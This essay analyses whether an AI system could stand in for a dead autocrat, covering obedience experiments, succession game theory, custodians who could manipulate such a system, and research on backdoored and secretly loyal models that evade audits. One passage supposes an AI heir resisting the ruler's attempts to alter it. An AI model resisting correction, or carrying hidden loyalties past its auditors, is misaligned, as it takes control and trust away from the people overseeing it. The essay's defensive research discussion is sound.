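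All these experiments differ greatly from a command crisis. The participants could refuse without risking prison, a university or employer backed the machine, and no rival machine or general was giving contrary orders. Soldiers' training might make them more compliant than students or office workers, but it also teaches them to obey a particular chain of command. The experiments do suggest that people will take orders from a machine if they accept the institution behind it, but in a disputed succession the factions are fighting over that institution.

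### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and oversee the state's purchases of goods and services. He promised that it would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). EUISS (2025), a European Union research institute, noted that no country had previously appointed an AI system as a minister. Albania was a favourable place to try this because the state had already moved about 95% of its services online (Brojka, *AI in public Procurement*, 2026) and officials were using AI to help bring the country's laws into line with the EU's.

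When Rama presented Diella to parliament, opposition members banged their fists on desks and shouted over him, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. The government also played a speech by Diella, which included the claim that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", as Semini (2025) reported in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*.

Nearly a year later, Rama was still saying that Diella would eventually help evaluate tenders, but the government had not fully explained how, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By then, prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella, accusing them of rigging tenders for a criminal group. Those tenders did not include Diella's own development, and the investigation was continuing. *World's first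 virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that the actor Anila Bisha had sued the government for using her face and voice for Diella without her consent. The government denies misusing her likeness.

Diella has apparently never had to overrule an official who wanted to resist, so its case does not show whether people would obey. Its authority came from Rama, a living prime minister who could dismiss anyone who ignored it, and a dead ruler could not provide that backing. The scandal shows that opponents could discredit a stand-in by accusing the people who built it, even if they found no fault in its rulings. Some of those accusations might be justified.

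### A dead man's video in an Arizona court

In May 2025, an Arizona judge watched an AI version of a dead man speak before sentencing the man's killer. Gabriel Horcasitas had shot Christopher Pelkey during a confrontation between drivers in 2021, and a jury had convicted him of manslaughter. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had struggled with what to say at the sentencing, so she had her brother's likeness speak. The video opened with a disclosure that AI had recreated him, and the likeness later told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness.

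*A Dead Man's AI Doppelgänger Spoke in Court* (Prada, 2026) reports that the judge, Todd Lang, said "I loved that AI" and then imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years, while noting that the likeness had not asked for it. Prosecutors had sought nine years.

On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. The judges wrote that the video showed a version of Pelkey and his thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister", according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. They concluded that the video had played some part in the length of the sentence and had made the sentencing unfair. According to KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026), it also erased the line between what the family thought Pelkey would have said and what he might really have said. Prosecutors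 are appealing to the state's Supreme Court.

The video impressed Lang, an experienced official who knew it was artificial, which would encourage a regime that wanted to use a stand-in. But although the video's message was one of forgiveness, he gave a harsher sentence than the prosecutors had requested. Commanders might likewise be moved by a stand-in and still do what they already wanted to do.

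A faction that disliked a stand-in's order could borrow the appeal judges' reasoning and say the order came from the imagination of the ruler's staff. A ruler could partly answer this objection by recording his approval of the system before he died, which Pelkey never did for his likeness. But he could not approve its rulings on events that had not yet happened.

The case differs from a command crisis. The video contained no orders, nine of Pelkey's relatives and friends spoke at the same hearing, and the judge took no personal risk by listening to the video. Prison staff will also carry out whatever sentence the courts finally settle on, but commanders in a succession struggle would have no higher court that each could expect the others to obey.

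### Needing fewer people to obey

If commanders might refuse to obey, a ruler could try to rely on fewer of them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how this might happen, and Davidson discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems became able to do those jobs, leaders could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to the leaders. Developers could also build in secret loyalties that security tests did not detect, or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

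Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mainly discuss small groups that take power, including in democracies. But a regime could also use automated forces to stay in power after its ruler dies, and it would not have to automate the whole army. Suppose machines that always obey the stand-in replace four of the ten commanders' forces. The regime then needs only two of the six remaining commanders to obey, so a commander who obeys needs only one of the other five to join him. If he thinks each of them is 55% likely to do so, his estimate of the chance that the regime holds rises from 62% to 98%. The tipping point falls from about 63% to about 28%. The machines would add their own strength and also make human commanders more willing to obey.

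This calculation assumes that the machines work and that the stand-in controls them. A secret loyalty built into them would be especially dangerous to a dead ruler, who could no longer order an inspection or dismiss the engineer responsible. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers and audit it for hidden loyalties. A ruler who followed that advice would make it harder for one engineer to take control of his army, but his stand-in would have to control several systems built by different people.

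Automated forces would still need technicians to repair the machines, load their weapons and keep their communications running. The regime could watch and pay them more easily than soldiers because there would be fewer of them, but each could do more damage by refusing to work. Automation might also make a crisis bloodier. Officers told Singh that they were unwilling to sacrifice their men for a lost cause, which is one reason coups tend to end quickly. An automated unit might go on fighting after the officers on its side had given up.

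Militaries in 2026 are far from being able to replace soldiers with machines. Armies use large numbers of drones, some of which can steer themselves towards a target in the last part of a flight. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using only drones and ground robots, but soldiers directed them from a distance. Holding a capital means guarding ministries, searching buildings, controlling crowds and keeping prisoners, perhaps for weeks, and no army is publicly known to have machines that can do all this without soldiers. If a ruler died this year, human commanders would decide whether to launch his drones.

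## Who controls a dead ruler's AI

Commanders would receive an AI stand-in's orders through the people who keep its computers working, write the questions it answers and send out the results. A custodian is a person or body that controls access to a stand-in, its inputs or its outputs. A custodian who can dictate the answers of a stand-in that everyone else obeys has inherited the dead ruler's power, regardless of title.

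In the past, people who spoke for dead rulers usually found it easier to produce a convenient answer than to get others to obey it.

### Four earlier custodians

When an Inca emperor died, his successor took over the government but not the dead man's property. The emperor's other descendants formed a kin group, the panaqa, which kept his mummy and managed his estate. Attendants fed and dressed the royal mummies, which had their own houses and servants, according to the Spanish chroniclers cited in *The After-Life of Inka Rulers* (2010). The panaqa also controlled which wishes were attributed to the dead man. *Bundles served in death as in life* (2024) describes female mediums who answered for the mummies on behalf of the surviving courtiers or their descendants. It also quotes the conquistador Pedro Pizarro, who thought most of the empire's people and treasure were "under the control of the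 dead".

The descendants lived off the dead ruler's revenues, according to the conquistador Juan de Betanzos's account on World History Commons, and each new emperor had to raise taxes or conquer more land for his own income. But no panaqa could run the empire through its mummy, because there were nearly a dozen panaqas and the reigning emperor had the army. In the civil war just before the Spanish conquest, Atahualpa's commanders burned the mummy of Topa Inca, whose panaqa had backed Atahualpa's rival. Spanish officials confiscated the royal mummies in 1559, after they realised the dead could inspire resistance, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Fascinating Afterlife of Peru’s Mummies*.

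Lenin's colleagues gained from keeping his last letter to the party from the public. He dictated it in December 1922 and January 1923, after several strokes, and in it he criticised the leading Bolsheviks and proposed removing Stalin as the party's general secretary. His widow, Nadezhda Krupskaya, gave it to the party leadership in May 1924, four months after he died. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, then Stalin's allies against Leon Trotsky, helped persuade the Central Committee to keep Stalin in his post. Delegates to that month's party congress heard the letter in closed meetings, and the congress did not debate it. Trotsky had the most to gain from publication, but in 1925, under pressure from the leadership, he denied in print that anyone had concealed a testament. Ordinary Soviet readers did not see the letter until 1956. By January 1926, Stalin was attacking Zinoviev in a book about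 the meaning of Leninism, and in 1936 he had both Zinoviev and Kamenev shot.

Hua Guofeng succeeded Mao Zedong as chairman of the Chinese Communist Party in 1976, partly because of a note in which Mao wrote that he was at ease with Hua in charge. In February 1977, an editorial in the main party newspapers promised to uphold whatever decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. Critics called this the "Two Whatevers". It would have kept Deng Xiaoping out of office, since Mao had dismissed him the year before. Deng replied that Mao had admitted making mistakes, and in May 1978 his allies promoted an article arguing that practice was the only test of truth. Deng also had far more friends than Hua among veteran officials and army commanders. He was the country's most powerful man by the end of 1978, and in June 1981 the party adopted a formal judgement on Mao's errors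 and replaced Hua as chairman.

Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, Iran's first Supreme Leader, died on 3 June 1989. The Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the leader, met the next day. President Ali Khamenei lacked the religious rank that the constitution required, but Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament, told the members that Khomeini had privately called Khamenei suitable for the post. Sixty of them voted for him. Khomeini had tried to guard against such claims. In his will, which Khamenei had read aloud to the Assembly that morning, he disowned any words attributed to him unless they were in his own voice, in handwriting that experts had confirmed, or in a statement he made on state television. Rafsanjani's memory of a conversation met none of these tests. Rafsanjani became president that August but gradually lost influence to Khamenei, and in 2013 the council that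 vets candidates barred him from running again.

Of these custodians, only Stalin ended up ruling, and his control of party appointments probably helped him more than the suppression of a letter. The panaqas grew rich, and Rafsanjani held high office for a time. In each case, control of a dead ruler's words seems to have added to power the custodians already had, as it did for Kim Jong Il in North Korea. Hua relied more on Mao's words than the others did on their rulers' words, and he lost the struggle for power.

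### Points of control over a stand-in

The custodian of an AI system can influence its answers in more ways than a medium or an archivist could. In the earlier example of the country whose dead ruler wanted cheap bread and banned foreign loans, the finance minister might run the stand-in and want to borrow.

| Point of control | How the minister could use it |
|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds | Substitute a version that favours borrowing |
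| Training data | Add forged rulings before engineers train or retrain the model |
| Instructions | Rewrite the definition of a loan |
| The archive the system consults | Remove the ruler's angriest speeches about foreign banks |
| The briefing on the case | Understate the treasury's reserves |
| The choice among repeated answers | Ask until the system approves the loan, then publish that answer |
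| The translation of answers into orders | Turn approval of one small loan into a general permission to borrow |

Tampering with the weights or the training data takes engineers, but it may not take many forged documents. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. Few people would notice 250 extra papers among the records of a thirty-year reign. But the experiments used simple triggers, and shifting a model's judgement on foreign debt might take more documents.

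A minister needs no technical skill to slant the AI's briefing, choose among its answers or stretch its orders. Because he doesn't alter the system, engineers who inspected it afterwards would find nothing wrong. He can also decline to ask it a question, much as the Soviet congress declined to debate Lenin's letter.

### Asking until the answer is right

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose the stand-in, given an honest briefing, would approve the loan in 20% of its answers and refuse it in the rest. If the minister asks n times in private, and each answer is independent, the chance that he gets at least one approval is:

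1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

For ten attempts, this is 89%. He publishes the genuine approval with the system's reasons and deletes the refusals.

A commander who knows that the minister could do this should learn very little from the approval. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the system leans towards the loan, approving it 80% of the time, or against it, approving it 20% of the time. An approval from a single attempt would raise his confidence that the system leans towards the loan from 50% to 80%. If the minister had ten private attempts, an approval would raise it only to 53%, because the minister would probably have obtained an approval either way.

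Taking a majority vote of five copies only reduces the problem. Each panel of five would approve the loan about 5.8% of the time, so a minister who secretly convened ten panels would have a 45% chance of getting at least one approval. Engineers could switch off the randomness so that the same words always produce the same answer, but the minister could then reword the question, for example by calling the "foreign loan" an "advance payment for copper", which the system might accept.

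The remedy is to set the wording of the question and the number of attempts in advance, and to publish every answer. Someone other than the minister would have to make sure he complied.

### What safeguards can prevent

Banerjee and Aarne address hackers and disloyal insiders in the American government and AI companies, but several of their safeguards would also suit an AI standing in for a dead ruler. They recommend regularly checking the model in use against a fingerprint of the approved one, requiring several people to authorise a new model, and keeping logs that nobody can alter.

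A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the weights gives a different code. If the ruler publishes the fingerprint before he dies, anyone who can inspect the running system can detect a substitution. The fingerprint should also cover the instructions and the archive, because a custodian could change them without touching the weights. It would not reveal tampering from before the ruler approved the model. Each time engineers retrain the system after his death, someone else must approve a new fingerprint. Banerjee and Aarne consider integrity much harder to verify during training because the weights keep changing.

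Digital signatures would stop the minister from inventing a ruling, and a complete log of questions would stop him from hiding the refusals. But if he has his own copy of the weights, he can try different wordings in private until he finds one that nearly always produces an approval. He can then put that wording to the official system once, and the log would contain only that question and its answer.

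To stop anyone from practicing with the system in private, the ruler could encrypt the weights and divide the key among five people, any three of whom could start the system together. One or two dishonest keyholders could not run it alone unless somebody had kept an unencrypted copy. But any three could also keep it switched off, and if three died or fled abroad, nobody could consult it again.

The army, the security service and the party could instead each run a copy of the AI. Whenever one announced a ruling, the others could ask their own copies the same question, which would expose forgeries and make unusual answers look suspicious. But if the copies disagreed, each faction could claim the dead ruler's support, much as each Inca panaqa could with its own mummy.

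Public access would go further, because anyone could repeat the government's question and compare the results, but few autocracies would accept it. The comparison would be useful only if the government also published the briefing, which might contain military or financial secrets. People could also ask repeatedly and pick the answers that suited them. If the stand-in criticised the new leadership in one answer out of a thousand, a million questions would produce about a thousand criticisms for opponents to circulate. Foreign governments could test how it responded to threats.

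These measures expose cheating, but they don't help if the people who see it are taking part. Three key holders who agree on the ruling they want can start the system, slant the briefing and sign the result. In 1924, the whole Central Committee knew what Lenin had written in his letter, and nobody doubted that it was genuine, but those with the power to act on it agreed to keep Stalin in his post.

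Safeguards also work only if someone can punish a cheat who is exposed. Khomeini's will contained a sensible rule for authenticating his words, and the Assembly disregarded it within hours. An autocracy has no outside court like the one in the Christian Science case. The nearest substitute is probably a balance among armed factions, whose commanders could all desert a minister they caught cheating, as in Myerson's court. Safeguards would be most useful while several factions of similar strength distrusted one another. Once one faction controlled the capital, it could collect the keys and change the rules.

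### Loyalties hidden in the model

Publishing a model's fingerprint does not help if somebody corrupted the model before the ruler approved it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing of the loyalty. A stand-in that favoured the deputy in the succession but gave sound rulings on everything else would fit this definition.

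*A research agenda for secret loyalties* distinguishes hidden loyalties that operate only after a trigger, such as a password, from those that could influence everything a model does. It also gives an example of similar behaviour in a public product. In July 2025, observers found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said that it had not intended this and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

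Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, have since built such loyalties on purpose. They trained three sizes of an open model to encourage extreme, harmful actions in favour of one politician under narrow conditions, and to behave like ordinary assistants the rest of the time. Auditors who could only question the models found them hard to tell from normal ones. Knowing the politician's name helped, but detection rates remained low. Checking the training data worked better, though it became less precise as the researchers mixed in more clean data. The loyalty persisted even when only about 3% of the training examples were poisoned.

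*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a broader test of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. For the hardest group, it averaged 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than about two percentage points. The investigator was a fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better. But the researchers implanted each behaviour by narrow training, which may make it easier to find than one that developed gradually.

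Auditors may have more success if they can examine the model's internal workings. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on eight models that denied having a hidden goal. A probe's score is the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing would score 50%. The probes scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the models, but only 63% on the worst. A review of such methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), cautions that probes show what information a model contains, but not whether the model uses it. A stand-in has to know a great deal about the deputy whether or not it favours him, so finding that knowledge would not show that it does.

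*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not require auditors to know the trigger. Auditors briefly train a model on examples that openly show the behaviour they suspect, letting only a small, random share of its adjustable numbers change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up faster than one that does not. Kane and colleagues tried this on an open model known to claim falsely that it had run computer code. With 5% of the numbers free to change, false claims reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced. Two behaviours the model was not known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, stayed at 0%. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model, but these did not include the one with the loyalty to Russia. Kane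 and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

Auditors checking a dead ruler's AI for hidden loyalties would at least have few people to consider, since only a few could plausibly take power. They could give the AI the same dispute several times, changing only the names, and see whether it favored one claimant. That should catch a crude bias, but it might miss a loyalty triggered by a password.

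The more promising auditing methods require access to the weights or the training data, which the custodians control. A corrupt custodian could also supply the auditors' tools. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter, and it recommends that governments get their testing tools and the systems they test from different sources.

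Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the intelligence and situational awareness to scheme on someone's behalf in many different circumstances. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a hidden loyalty can cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, one of which is that its maker can train it in reliably. Deciding a succession takes much less ability, since one biased ruling at the right moment could be enough. Broader scheming would matter for a system that had to last for decades. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes a model that secretly serves one person and passes the loyalty on to later models. If a stand-in secretly loyal to a deputy helped engineers build its replacement, that influence could outlast the deputy.

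### Whether papers are easier to bend

A defender of AI stand-ins could reply that no archive has ever met the standard these objections set. Rafsanjani reported a private conversation with Khomeini, and the Assembly could not ask Khomeini whether it had taken place. If several factions can question a stand-in, they can compare such a claim with its answers. Hua could pick whichever of Mao's sayings he liked, but anyone with access to a stand-in could have asked about the ones he left out. Corrupting a stand-in may also require accomplices, and an engineer who changes the weights for the minister can later blackmail him or tell his rivals.

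This is a good argument against relying on the memories of a dead ruler's friends, but a weaker one against relying on written documents. Lenin's letter had the same text in 1956 as in 1923, and a copy had reached the *New York Times* by 1926, so the Soviet leadership could suppress it at home but could not revise it. By contrast, if custodians retrain an AI stand-in and destroy the old version, nobody can find out how it used to answer. Readers can also check a quotation against the original page, but a stand-in's ruling on a new question has no original to check against. Everyone could see that Hua was choosing the quotations, whereas a biased ruling from a machine may pass as impartial.

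In routine business, such as budgets and minor appointments, a record that people can question probably constrains its interpreters more than papers would, because many offices would use it every day and few of the decisions would be worth corrupting it for. People would have much more reason to corrupt it over the choice of a new ruler, and fewer people would probably be allowed to ask it about that. The ruler could make cheating harder by giving each faction a working copy while he was alive, but the factions could then use their copies to predict what he would do.

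## The danger of naming an heir, and whether an AI heir removes it

A ruler could prevent a dispute over his succession by naming an heir before he dies. According to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022), most authoritarian rulers today choose not to groom one because they fear he would seize power early.

In 1952, the political scientist John Herz called this danger the crown prince problem. A named heir gains power as soon as the ruler is gone, which gives him a motive to overthrow the ruler. His position also attracts officials and officers who want to be on good terms with the next ruler, and as this following grows, he gains the means to do so.

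Naming no heir is also dangerous. The elites then have no obvious person to support when the ruler dies, and one of them may stage a coup before then, hoping to become that person. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, call this the coordination problem.

In 1987 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed letting the eldest son inherit as a solution. The elites then know who will take over. The son is young enough to expect a long reign even if he waits, so Tullock thought him "wise to simply wait for his father to die".

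### When an heir gains by striking

Suppose an heir values the throne at 100 and expects the ruler to live another ten years. Each year there is a 10% chance that the ruler dismisses him. His chance of still being the heir after ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so waiting is worth about 35. A coup with even odds, and a loss of 20 if it fails, is worth:

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40

He strikes, although he would rather inherit peacefully if he could be sure of doing so. Small changes in his circumstances can reverse the decision:

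| | Waiting is worth | Striking is worth | He |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 35 | 40 | strikes |
| The ruler is older and has five years to live | 59 | 40 | waits |
| The ruler is younger and has 20 years to live | 12 | 40 | strikes |
| The risk of dismissal falls to 5% a year | 60 | 40 | waits |
| The coup's chance of success falls to 40% | 35 | 28 | waits |

The heir's age matters because waiting shortens his reign. Suppose each year on the throne is worth 2.5, every ruler lasts until he is 75, and an heir who waits has a 5% risk of dismissal each year. An heir of 35 would rule for 40 years if he took power now and 30 if he waited ten years. Waiting is worth 45 to him and a coup 40, so he waits. An heir of 60 would lose two-thirds of his reign by waiting ten years. Waiting is worth about 7.5 to him and a coup nearly 9, so he attempts a coup. This is why Tullock favours a son over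 a brother as heir.

These examples assume that a dismissed heir loses only the throne, but he may also lose his life. Zhou (2021), in *Last step to the throne*, counted 27 crown princes in China since 221 BC who lost their titles. The ruler who dismissed them, or the next ruler, executed 21 of them. If dismissal is as bad for an heir as a failed coup, the size of the penalty doesn't affect his choice. He compares only his chance of winning a coup, here 50%, with his chance of inheriting, here 35%. Harsher punishment for plotters will not deter him if dismissed heirs suffer it too.

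Zhou argues that an heir may rebel out of fear as well as greed. In Zhou's model, the heir gathers power over several periods, which improves his odds in a coup. In each period, he decides how hard to build up his power and whether to rebel, and the ruler then decides whether to dismiss him. At first the heir is too weak to be a threat. Near the end of the ruler's life, the ruler has little reason to dismiss him, because doing so would soon leave the regime without a successor. The danger is greatest in the middle, when the heir has become strong and the ruler is still healthy. An heir may keep a low profile for a while, but if the ruler lives long enough, the heir has to prepare for a fight.

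One implication is that a ruler should name a strong candidate late. Saudi Arabia's kings have not always been able to choose the timing. When Salman became king in 2015, his predecessor had already chosen who would be crown prince. Salman soon dismissed that man, and within about two years he had replaced the next one with his own 31-year-old son, Mohammed bin Salman.

### Heirs and the survival of kings

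Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some states practised primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits. In others the elites elected the king, usually from the royal family, and in a third group the throne passed to the king's next brother, a rule called agnatic seniority. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a king as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him out, or if he died in a civil war. Dividing the share deposed by the average reign gives a rough yearly risk:

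| | Eldest son inherits | Elites elect | Next brother inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Rough risk of deposition per year | 0.7% | 4% | 6% |
| Average age gap between king and successor in years | 22 | 15 | 10 |

Kings under primogeniture still faced a risk of deposition about 63% lower than elected kings did after Kokkonen and Sundell controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats, the age of the state and the general trend over time. Perhaps only kings who were already strong could impose primogeniture. To check this, Kokkonen and Sundell compared periods within the 12 states that changed their succession rule. The risk was 66% lower in the periods of primogeniture, although a state may have changed its rule just when its kings were growing stronger for other reasons.

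They also conclude that an heir of the ruler's own age is worse than no heir, because kings whose brothers stood to inherit fared worse than elected ones. This is less certain, because with the same controls the difference was statistically significant in the comparisons within states but not on their preferred measure. They found that kings whose brothers succeeded them were about four times as likely to have been deposed as kings whose sons did. Depositions probably caused some of that gap by keeping sons from succeeding, since anyone who overthrows a king has good reason to keep the king's son off the throne.

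An heir also mattered after the king died. The same two researchers later studied 28 European states and found that a monarch's natural death substantially raised the risk of civil war, but that primogeniture reduced this risk. The blog post *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* summarises this work.

### Heirs in modern autocracies

Few autocrats today can rely on a law of inheritance. In *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, Brownlee (2007) examined 258 non-monarchical autocrats since the Second World War and found 22 cases in which a son might have succeeded his father. In seven of these, the ruler came to power before his party existed. Five of those seven rulers groomed sons, and all five sons took office. In the other 15 cases, the party was older than the ruler, and only three sons succeeded. Elites apparently accepted a son when they had no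 tested way of choosing anyone else.

Brownlee's figures cover who inherits and do not establish that grooming a son made the father safer. Brownlee also lists relatives who threatened rulers. Rafael Trujillo's brother plotted against him in the Dominican Republic in the 1930s, and Hafez al-Assad's brother attempted a coup in Syria in 1983. In Equatorial Guinea, Teodoro Obiang overthrew his uncle in 1979. Obiang did not wait for power even though his uncle was 18 years older.

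Two studies of formal succession rules support naming an heir. Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, found that dictators with institutionalised succession rules faced fewer coup attempts. Under such rules, some elites have more to gain by waiting than by plotting, so they are harder for plotters to recruit. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, found that African autocracies whose constitutions named the vice president as successor were more likely to have peaceful transitions. This fits her comparison of Guinea and Tanzania. She also found that naming an heir without a power base did not work.

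A strong heir may even protect the ruler. Konrad and Mui (2017), in *The prince*, accept that naming an heir makes him a more dangerous opponent, but point out that other plotters then have to defeat both the ruler and an heir who expects to inherit if the regime survives.

Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, disputes how much naming an heir itself reduces coups. If rulers name heirs mainly when they are already secure, regimes with heirs will have fewer coups even if the heirs make no difference. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that rulers do adjust their institutions to the dangers they face, sharing power when a popular revolt is the greater threat and concentrating it when insiders are.

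Sharman used a machine-learning model to estimate the yearly risk of a successful coup in about 100 countries between 1961 and 2006. When a country's risk was ten percentage points higher, it was 3.8 to 5.5 points less likely to have a vice president. This difference is noticeable because only 20% of the observations had one. But successful plotters often suspend the constitution, and with it the vice presidency, which could produce part of the correlation. El Salvador's junta suspended the vice presidency after its 1979 coup, and the country's estimated coup risk more than doubled the next year.

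When a ruler names an heir, it also becomes clear to the other contenders that they have lost. In 2017 Robert Mugabe, Zimbabwe's president, dismissed his vice president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, to clear the way for his wife, Grace. The army sided with Mnangagwa, who took power.

These findings can be reconciled. A ruler who controls the army can probably manage the risk of naming an heir and gain something from having one, but for a weak ruler the risk is serious. Li, Yu and Zhang (2015) similarly concluded from 169 long-serving dictators between 1875 and 2011 that rulers appoint successors only when they can remove them.

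### An AI as heir

Suppose a ruler announces that an AI will make decisions in his place after he dies. In theory, the AI is close to an ideal heir. It may have no desire for the throne. It has no troops or relatives, and it does not age, so waiting ten years would not shorten its reign. The ruler can also alter it or switch it off at any time during his life, which meets the condition that Li and colleagues found.

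Even an AI with no desire for wealth or luxury could have a reason to resist the ruler, much as a human heir might resist out of fear of dismissal. If its training has led it to pursue the ruler's aims as he once stated them, it might act to prevent him from altering it, because the alteration would stop it from pursuing those aims. How likely this is depends on unsolved problems of alignment.

The harder problem is that the qualities that make the AI safe for the ruler also make it a weak heir. In Meng's study, heirs needed their own resources to deter rival factions. A ruler could give the AI control of the army's payroll and communications, but whoever ran the AI would then control much of the state while the ruler was still alive.

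That person, the custodian, has the same motive as the human heir. Suppose control of the AI after the ruler's death would be worth 60 to its chief custodian, less than the throne because he would have to govern through a machine. If he faces the original ten-year wait and 10% yearly risk of dismissal, waiting is worth about 21 to him. A coup with even odds is worth 20, so he slightly prefers to wait. But the AI's existence may improve his odds, because officials would already expect to take its orders once the ruler was gone. If his chance of success rises to 60%, a coup is worth 28 and he prefers it to waiting.

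Other members of the elite may also find the ruler easier to discard. Without a successor, they have some reason to keep even a bad ruler alive, since his removal could start a fight that ruins them. An AI that can reassure them after his natural death can also reassure them after his murder. He could instruct it to serve only if he died naturally and to refuse to help anyone who had overthrown him. That would restore some of his protection if plotters believed the AI would obey. But the AI would depend on other people to tell it how he died, and his regime would lose its succession plan if a foreign assassin killed him.

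An AI heir also closes off promotion. Consider a general who thinks he has a one in five chance of becoming ruler when the present one dies. If the throne is worth 100 to him, patience is worth 20. A coup with a 30% chance of success and a loss of 20 on failure, which includes the loss of his present post, is worth:

0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16

A general who wants to rule would be disappointed by a human heir, but he has reason to wait, because the heir will eventually die or fall out with people and the general can hope to be next. If an AI is going to hold the top position indefinitely, waiting offers him no promotion and a coup becomes his better option.

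He might settle for security instead. With the same odds, he would stay loyal if he stood to lose more than about 43 by failing, so an AI that guaranteed his rank and income for life could make his present post too valuable to risk. This would work best on officials who never expected to rule and mainly feared a purge. It would work least well on ambitious commanders, who are also most able to stage a coup.

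A ruler might instead name a human heir and keep the AI in reserve. This could make matters worse, because the AI would be a backup that is always ready. When Zhou extended the model to two candidates, a ruler with a backup tolerated less power in his heir, which reduced trust between them and made conflict more likely. An AI could also disrupt the safe period at the end of the ruler's life, when he normally keeps a troublesome heir because he has no time to find another. If its presence raised the heir's risk of dismissal from 5% to 10% a year, the value of waiting in the original example would drop from 60 to 35, and an heir who had been willing to wait would become a threat to the ruler.

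### An AI that only names or confirms a human heir

A more modest system would settle only the succession and leave government to people. If the ruler names his heir in public and the AI only confirms the choice when he dies, the heir gains followers and a motive to move against him, as he would without the AI. The AI could still help by making the heir's position more secure. In China, according to Zhou, a crown prince whose mother was the empress had a stronger customary claim than other princes. Conflict with the ruler followed in 8.7% of those cases, compared with 20.1% for other crown princes. But a custom binds a ruler because many people expect him to follow it, whereas a ruler who can rewrite his AI can withdraw the heir's protection whenever he becomes suspicious. Greater protection may also encourage the ruler to name an heir earlier, which gives the heir longer to gather power.

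The ruler could also keep the name secret until he dies. An heir who doesn't know he has been chosen cannot recruit followers by promising them future office, and he has no more reason to strike than anyone else. Secrecy protects the ruler from disappointed candidates too. If five ministers each think they have a one-in-five chance of being the heir, each is in the position of the general who preferred to wait.

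Mexico's ruling party managed something similar without technology. Between 1934 and 2000, according to Sharman, the country had 11 peaceful transitions in which the outgoing president picked his successor from the cabinet. He made it appear that three or four ministers were in contention and told the party his decision as late as possible. The party then organised around the winner before the losers could act. But Mexican presidents served a single six-year term, so the secret had to last only until a known date. A ruler for life might have to keep it for twenty years and could not choose when it came out.

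Keeping the heir secret does little to solve the elites' half of the dilemma. While the ruler is alive, they cannot tell whether the hidden heir will keep them in their posts, so the backers of a sick ruler still have reason to look for a replacement. Knowing that an heir has been chosen may reassure them a little, provided they expect one another to accept him. The heir will also start with no following. Hafez al-Assad spent six years building support in Syria for his son Bashar, which he could not have done in secret. The AI's announcement might give the commanders someone to unite behind when the ruler dies, but Meng's findings suggest that an heir without a power base would have trouble staying in power.

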